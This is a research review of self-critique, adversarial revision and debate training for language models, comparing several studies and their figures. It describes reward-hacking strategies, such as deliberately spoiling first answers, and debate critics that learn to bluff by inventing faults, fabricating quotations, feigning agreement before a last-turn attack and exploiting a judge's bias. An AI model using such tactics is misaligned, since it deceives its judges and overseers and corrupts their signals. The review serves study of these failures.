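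Deliberately giving a wrong first answer can even earn a higher reward while the model still abandons right answers easily. If the model keeps a right answer against a wrong challenge only half the time, its reward averages 1.45. If it withholds the right answer at first and gives it after a wrong challenge 80% of the time, its reward averages at least 1.92. This strategy loses a point whenever the challenger finds the right answer, and it loses its advantage once the model reliably keeps right answers when challenged.

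Abbasloo and Cheng report having seen this exploit in their own system, and they ran three checks for it and related tricks. First-answer accuracy did not fall during training. The model also copied the challenger less when training rewarded the verdict, with its final answer matching the challenger's about 40% of the time, compared with 69% when training rewarded only the first answer. Badly formatted answers stayed below 2%.

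Average accuracy can rise even if a model spoils some of its first answers, so it is more informative to compare the model with one trained only to answer correctly, which is not rewarded for spoiling answers. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests in mathematics, science, code and general reasoning, before and after each model read its own challenge. It includes SCoRe, a 2024 method that trains a model to improve on its first attempt without showing it any opposing argument.

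| Model and training | First answer | After its own challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Trained for accuracy only | 54.1% | 50.1% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% | 53.2% |
| Self-disagreement | 55.6% | 55.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 27.0% | 19.9% |
| Trained for accuracy only | 37.0% | 23.1% |
| SCoRe | 32.9% | 31.5% |
| Self-disagreement | 36.9% | 37.8% |

After training with self-disagreement, models' first answers were as good as those after training for accuracy alone, which is strong evidence against widespread spoiling. The table also shows that untrained models lost several points when they revised their answers after disagreeing with themselves, while trained models gained less than one point.

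An outside challenger was more useful. The researchers gave the untrained and trained versions of Qwen the same first answers, about 53% of them right, and the same counterarguments from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini had to argue against every answer, and its own answers were right only 36% of the time. The untrained model finished with 52.3% right and the trained model with 66.4%. The trained model's result was well above both the first answers and Gemini's, so it was choosing between them with some skill.

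Training also made the model less likely to change its answer when challenged. In the same test, it kept right answers against wrong challenges 78.0% of the time, up from 30.6%, but accepted right challenges only 73.4% of the time, down from 97.0%. Most of the improvement came from keeping right answers, which the untrained model had done poorly. Telling an untrained model to keep its answer unless the challenge proved it wrong did not achieve the same balance, especially with Gemma.

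The verdict concerns only the challenger's final answer, as with the earlier rewards for correct verdicts, so the model can earn the reward even when it accepts an invented fault.

### Whether the method needs an answer key

All three methods depend on labels that identify the right answers. Wang and colleagues' game uses known answers to choose which critic appears and to judge whether the revision succeeds, although they describe it as working without supervision from people or stronger models. In self-disagreement, the model also plays the challenger, and a program compares the first answer, the challenger's answer and the final answer with a reference. Known answers were also used to select its 476 training questions, which the model solved more than 5% and at most 60% of the time before training.

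The coin problem shows what would happen if the model supplied the labels too. Suppose it wrongly believes that the answer is 100%, and a critic correctly objects. If the model changes its answer to 75%, the change counts as right to wrong under its own label, and ReCrit's reward is −1, compared with 0.6 for keeping 100%. Training would then teach the model to resist true criticism of the errors it cannot see. Adversarial revision therefore protects against false critiques in tasks where the correct answers come from a source other than the model, but it does not remove the circularity when the model judges itself.

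Some of the benefit might carry over to other tasks, because a trained model needs no answer key when people use it. Self-disagreement raised Qwen's accuracy under challenge on all nine tests, including one on murder mysteries, which the training questions did not cover. But the questions in all nine tests have known answers, and Abbasloo and Cheng leave open whether the method can work where answers cannot be checked.

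Resistance to empty objections may be the easiest part of this training to keep. In one version, Abbasloo and Cheng replaced every challenge to Qwen with the same vague passage about a lack of rigour. Accuracy under challenge still rose by 2.7 points, compared with 5.9 for the full method. Because such a passage gives no reason for any particular change, a developer could reward a model for leaving an essay as it was without having to grade the essay. But that would not teach the model how to respond to objections that do give reasons.

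ReCrit's four outcomes assume that an answer is either right or wrong, but a revision to an essay or research report can repair one paragraph and damage another. The labels would therefore have to apply to individual faults. A developer could plant a known fault in a text, such as a reversed date, then reward the model for accepting a critique that identifies it and for rejecting one that claims the same fault in the original text. This method would use planted errors, as Self-Play Critic does, and would not need a grade for the whole text. It would cover only the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant, and a person or another model would still have to judge weak arguments and poor structure.

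## Whether an opponent finds real faults or learns to bluff

When a model learns to revise under criticism, an answer key shows which critiques are false, but debate training has no such check. The critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects the answer, so training favours either finding real faults or inventing persuasive ones, depending on which gets more answers rejected.

### A critic that attacked every solution

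Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which the critic invented faults. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH. Qwen3-30B was both the generator and the critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The researchers compared four sources of reward: known answers, the judge alone, the judge after one critique, and the judge after a longer exchange in which the generator replied and the critic had the last word. Accuracy on new problems rose in all four runs. Both kinds of debate did better than the judge alone but worse than known answers.

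Meanwhile, after about 50 steps of the longer debate, the judge began to reject more and more correct answers. In the transcripts, the critic attacked every solution in harsh, emphatic language, for example by insisting that it fell short of a complete proof. In the longer debate, the critic also learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when Qwen3-30B was also the judge.

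The researchers blame the rules of the game. The critic gains nothing by admitting that an answer is right, and it speaks last.

They showed results from only one random seed and put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the baseline. They also limited each turn to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of these problems, and think the researchers set the limit to weaken it. If so, some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to fit skills it already had into a short answer.

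### How accuracy can rise while the judge rejects almost everything

A generator can learn from a judge that rejects most of its correct answers, as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers subtracted the mean reward of each group of answers to the same problem, so a critic that lowers every reward equally has no effect on training.

Suppose half the answers are correct, and the judge accepts 10% of the correct ones and 4% of the wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.07, so correct answers average 0.03 above it and wrong answers average 0.03 below it. Acceptance rates of 90% and 84% would give the same differences from the mean.

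A critic like this can even be better than none. The judge in the earlier example, which the generator has learned to fool, accepts 90% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones. Suppose the critic persuades it to reject 89% of the correct answers it would have accepted and 95% of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts about 10% of correct answers and 4% of wrong ones. The gap between the two rates grows from 5 to 6 percentage points, although the judge now rejects about 90% of correct answers and the critic earns 93% of the available reward.

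The judge's overall accuracy can also fall because the generator has improved. At these acceptance rates, the judge's verdicts are right for 53% of answers when half the answers are correct. If training raises the share of correct answers to 80%, its verdicts are right for only 27%, even though its acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers haven't changed.

The signal is faint, however. In a group of eight answers, four of them correct, the judge rejects all eight about 56% of the time, and the generator learns nothing from that group. About 29% of the answers it does accept are wrong, and training reinforces those too. With n correct and n wrong answers, the standard error of the difference between the acceptance rates t and f is

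√((t(1 − t) + f(1 − f)) / n).

The difference of 0.06 is twice its standard error when n is about 143. The experiment ran 512 debates at each training step, which would be enough to detect it. If the critic became more persuasive and the rates fell to 1% and 0.4%, the judge would still favour correct answers by the same ratio, but n would have to be about 1,540. In addition, 95% of the groups would contain no accepted answer. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, enlarges the rewards in the remaining groups and the noise equally. If bluffs work so well that the two rates become equal, more data will not help.

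In a similar case from Google DeepMind's study, Kenton and colleagues told both the generator and the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The generator learned to ignore the instruction. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept believing them, yet the generator's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without those instructions. So a critic can bluff a great deal without stopping the generator from learning, at least in mathematics and with models that already have much of the ability they need.

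### What Google DeepMind's critic learned

In their preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues put no limit on critique length. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long text. The researchers think critics will hack the judge by default unless developers restrict the players.

They limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess, but let it reason privately at any length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, and Kenton and colleagues worry that in suppressing the critic's tricks they may also have kept some substantive criticisms from the judge.

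With the limits in place, the critic developed two main habits. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped or not justified, which convinced the judge, and it quibbled about ambiguous wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem had to be real. The quibbles sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority. Even the first habit could produce false critiques, because the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, and a skipped step is a real fault that doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong.

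Some critiques were very good. In one problem, two sums of ratios of positive numbers add up to 8, and the task is to minimize their product. If the first sum is E, the product is E(8 − E), which is smallest when E is as far as possible from 4. The generator took the lowest value allowed by a condition that E must satisfy, about 3.62, and got a product of about 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, the critic explained that no positive numbers produce that value of E, because the equation they would have to solve has only one real root. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. The lowest possible value of E is about 3.81, so the correct answer is about 15.97.

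In another debate, the generator correctly solved a problem about three terms of a geometric sequence. It considered x = 1 separately and ruled it out. The critic called this a contradiction that invalidated the solution. The judge checked the terms for x = 1, found that 0, 1 and 2/3 do not form a geometric sequence, and rejected the criticism.

Bluffing worked better when the judge was weakened. In those experiments, the critic mostly stopped examining the mathematics. It made up quotations from the generator's answer, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question, and added bold type and capital letters. Its valid criticisms were nearly all about copying mistakes. When the researchers let the generator reply, it also used capitals and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematical details.

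Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference. The default prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" with a primary duty to the truth, and another prompt instructed it to give the strongest possible evidence against the answer. The critic often conceded early in training under both prompts, but rarely by the end.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic bluffed because it could not tell which answers were wrong. They trained a critic on a fixed set of answers with known labels. It learned reasonably well when rewarded for giving the right verdict itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the right verdict. The critic could therefore recognise wrong answers but had trouble convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

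This result weakens the case for debate, which assumes that true criticisms are easier to argue for than false ones. It does not refute that case, because the honest critic had to defend correct answers as well as attack wrong ones, which is harder than ordinary debate, where the critic only attacks.

### Whether the critic has to be trained

If training teaches a critic to bluff, a developer could freeze the critic's weights and prompt it to find faults. The evidence on whether this works is contradictory. Frozen critics did not help in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, but the research group Arcadia Alignment found in 2026 that a prompted critic worked about as well as an optimised one.

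Arcadia did not update any weights. For each question, its researchers sampled 50 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each answer, and recorded how likely a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, was to call the answer correct after reading each critique. They then imitated training by selection. An optimised generator draws n answers at random from the 50 and keeps the one the judge likes best. If r is an answer's rank, with 50 for the judge's favourite, the chance of choosing it is

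(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ.

With n = 10, the favourite has an 18% chance, the top five together have 65%, and the bottom half together have 0.1%. An optimised critic does the reverse by drawing several critiques of an answer and keeping the one that lowers the judge's confidence most.

On programming problems, selecting answers with the judge alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a prompted critic removed this effect. Selecting the critic's most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on programming, formal proofs or grid puzzles. The researchers call the result inconclusive because the study covered only 28 questions and the estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger.

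The two studies differ in several ways that could account for the disagreement.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the generator improves | Training changes its weights | Selection among sampled answers |
| Can a trick spread from one question to others? | Yes | No |
| Critiques behind each answer's reward | 1 | 50 |
| Private reasoning by the critic | Yes | No |
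| Judge | Reasons, then votes eight times | Gives a one-word verdict |
| Tasks | Competition mathematics | Programming, formal proofs and grid puzzles |

The second row may matter most. Selection can find a misleading answer only if the model already writes such answers, and it has to find a new one for each question, whereas training can turn an occasional trick into a habit. In Google DeepMind's baseline, for example, the generator came to imitate the judge or critic in almost every answer. A prompted critic may cope with occasional misleading answers but not with habitual ones. Arcadia's researchers similarly suggest that optimising the critic may begin to help only once the generator has learned to exploit the prompted one.

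The number of critiques could matter too. Arcadia scored each answer against its unoptimised critic by averaging the judge's confidence over all the critiques, so one bad critique had little effect. In a follow-up, one of the researchers tested averaging many critiques separately from choosing the most damaging one. Averaging helped a lot, while choosing made little difference except on programming problems with a rebuttal. A generator in debate training normally faces one critique per answer, so it would not get the benefit of averaging from a frozen critic.

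Arcadia's prompt forbade the critic to concede, whereas Google DeepMind's critic had to learn this in training. A different prompt could therefore have produced some of the behavior that Google DeepMind's critic learned. Kenton and colleagues do not report which prompt their frozen critics used or give figures for those runs.

The results behind Arcadia's averages also vary between questions. Choosing stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the better critiques included an input that made the program fail. It hurt on another problem, because even the best critique contained no such input, only general suspicions.

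One of Arcadia's examples shows how hard it is to call a critique true or false. A walker starts at the centre of a tree with N arms, each M steps long, and moves to a random neighbouring point each turn. The program must compute the average number of moves it takes to visit every point. The generator guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1) because it fitted the sample case. A weak critique tested several small cases, wrongly concluded that the formula fitted them all, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A strong critique tested two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and claimed that the right value was 4, after which the judge's confidence fell to zero.

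Arcadia's researchers count this as a successful counterexample, but the right value is 5. The walker takes one move to reach the end of an arm and one to return, then needs three more on average to reach the other end. The critique was right that the program fails on this input but wrong about what the output should be. The same arithmetic would have made a correct answer of 5 look wrong.

An older result favours training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were 4 percentage points more accurate when they read debates between fully trained debaters than between the same models before that training. Training a single model to argue for an answer without an opponent brought no such gain. However, the judge did about as well when it read two opposing arguments whose writers had not seen each other's work. Trained debaters may therefore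 have helped by presenting more useful information, not by exposing each other's false claims. Because both debaters were trained, the study also does not isolate the effect of training a critic.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

An untrained critic can also fail if it has no more knowledge than the judge or if the judge does not check what it reads. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied both problems. In its debates, one model solves a problem, a second copy of that model is free to agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judges. The critic is not trained to win.

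The researchers score the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge cannot do well by accepting everything. The table compares a judge that sees only the answer with one that also sees a single critique. Its figures come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, in which the same researchers added mathematics.

| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Answer only | With a critique |
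| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.896 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.709 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.752 |
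| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The critique clearly helped in four of the eight cases and made little difference in the other four. The researchers count five successes, but they compare debate with a baseline in which the generator keeps arguing for its answer, which often makes the judge too trusting. The fifth is gpt-oss in mathematics, where the judge did just as well with the answer alone.

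In the original five cases, which covered code and logic, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated a critique as a claim to check. In those cases, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than in the baseline and rejected correct ones about as often. Each case met both conditions or neither, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more.

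The second condition fails because the gpt-oss judge tended to summarise the critique instead of examining the answer. When it reached a correct verdict from the answer alone, it had done its own checking in 67% of the cases that the researchers reviewed, compared with only 16% when it had a critique to read.

Two programming examples from *When does debate help a weak judge?* show that a correct critique can fail if the judge doesn't check it properly. In the first, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. On its own, the judge traced the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic then pointed out that the total for n points is always at least 2n − 1, so three points can't give a total of 3. The judge confirmed that the minimum was 5, saw that the program missed this, and rejected it. In the second, the critic correctly warned that a program failed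 when n = 0, but the judge falsely claimed that the program handled zero as a special case and approved it.

The judges also tended to follow the critic when it was wrong. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases in a class that it labeled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because critics make more mistakes on harder problems, but the researchers think the judge was mostly accepting the critic's claims without checking them.

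A judge that accepts objections without checking them does little harm while the critic is honest. In the cases where debate helped, the critic mostly erred by approving wrong answers rather than by inventing faults. Suppose half the answers are wrong, and an honest critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. An answer it objects to then has an 89% chance of being wrong, so a judge that follows the critic will usually be right. After debate training, the critic objects to almost everything, so an objection leaves the answer's chance of being wrong at about 50%. The judge can learn only from the critic's reasons, which the weaker judges often failed to check. Results with untrained critics may therefore make debate training look safer than it is.

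### Whether it matters that critiques are true

Kenton and colleagues tolerate a critic that lies, because they keep only the generator's first answer and want it to survive the strongest possible attack. Even the critic's advantage of going second can be useful, since the generator has to write a solution convincing enough to withstand an attack tailored to it. The experiment with the Llama judge partly supports their view, because the generator improved while the critic bluffed.

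They were still disappointed with what their critic wrote. They had hoped it would argue like a determined defence lawyer, but it also wrote in capitals about catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. A lawyer's false arguments are useful if they force the other side to prove its case, whereas the capitals only test whether the judge can ignore them.

Bluffs could also affect what the generator learns to write. If the critic often wins by quibbling about wording, the generator can gain reward by writing answers that are harder to quibble with. Those answers may be clearer or just longer and more defensive, and researchers could not tell which from accuracy on mathematics problems.

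For other purposes, critiques have to be true. When a verifier's reviews become labels for the next round of training, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, an invented fault can cause a correct proof to be labeled as bad. DeepSeek added a meta-verifier for this reason. A false critique can also make a model abandon a correct answer when it revises its work. People who read false critiques of code waste time looking for bugs that do not exist, and may start ignoring the critic.

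Kenton and colleagues suggest that, after debate training, developers could sometimes run the whole debate on a deployed model's work to catch bad behaviour. This depends on honest critiques. A critic that objects to everything would raise an alarm every time, so the developer would need a judge that could tell which alarms were real. The training runs described here show that a judge can quickly lose that ability.

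The critic and generator also share weights in both experiments, so the model that learns to make up quotations is the one developers later deploy. Prompts keep the two roles apart, and Google DeepMind's generator did not adopt the critic's habits in its first answers. Kenton and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether debate training affects deception more broadly.

### Proposed repairs

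The researchers who trained against the Llama judge suggested two changes. The first is to have both sides submit their final statements simultaneously, which would stop the critic from pretending to agree and then attacking when nobody can reply. The critic could still attack correct answers in its first turn. The second is to penalize the critic heavily when the generator shows that a critique is spurious. But if the same judge decides whether the generator has succeeded, the generator will learn to call every critique spurious. The researchers had tested neither change and were unsure whether such patches would work or whether subtler problems would replace the old ones.

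Elasky and colleagues propose changing the critic's reward. If the critic disagrees with the generator, the judge picks a winner, which gains reward, and the other loses reward. If they agree, neither gains reward, and both lose reward if they are wrong. The researchers plan to train with this rule but have not yet done so.

Suppose a new rule gives the winner 1, the loser −1, and a critic that agrees 0. If a bluff against a correct answer succeeds 30% of the time, it scores −0.4 on average, so the critic does better by agreeing. Under Google DeepMind's rule, the same bluff scores 0.3 on average, and a critic that agrees and is believed gets 0. The new rule therefore discourages bluffs that succeed less than half the time. It would not have helped with a judge that rejects 90% of correct answers after a harsh critique, because bluffs would still score 0.8 on average.

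Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws, which would also spare the critic from attacking a correct answer. In preliminary tests, these debates did no better than training without a critic, though the researchers again give no figures. They suggest looking for better protocols, adding rules to the judge's prompt or using a stronger judge. A stronger judge reduced bluffing in their experiments, but a judge that reliably detects bluffs may be hard to find for tasks on which the generator is already ahead of the available judges.
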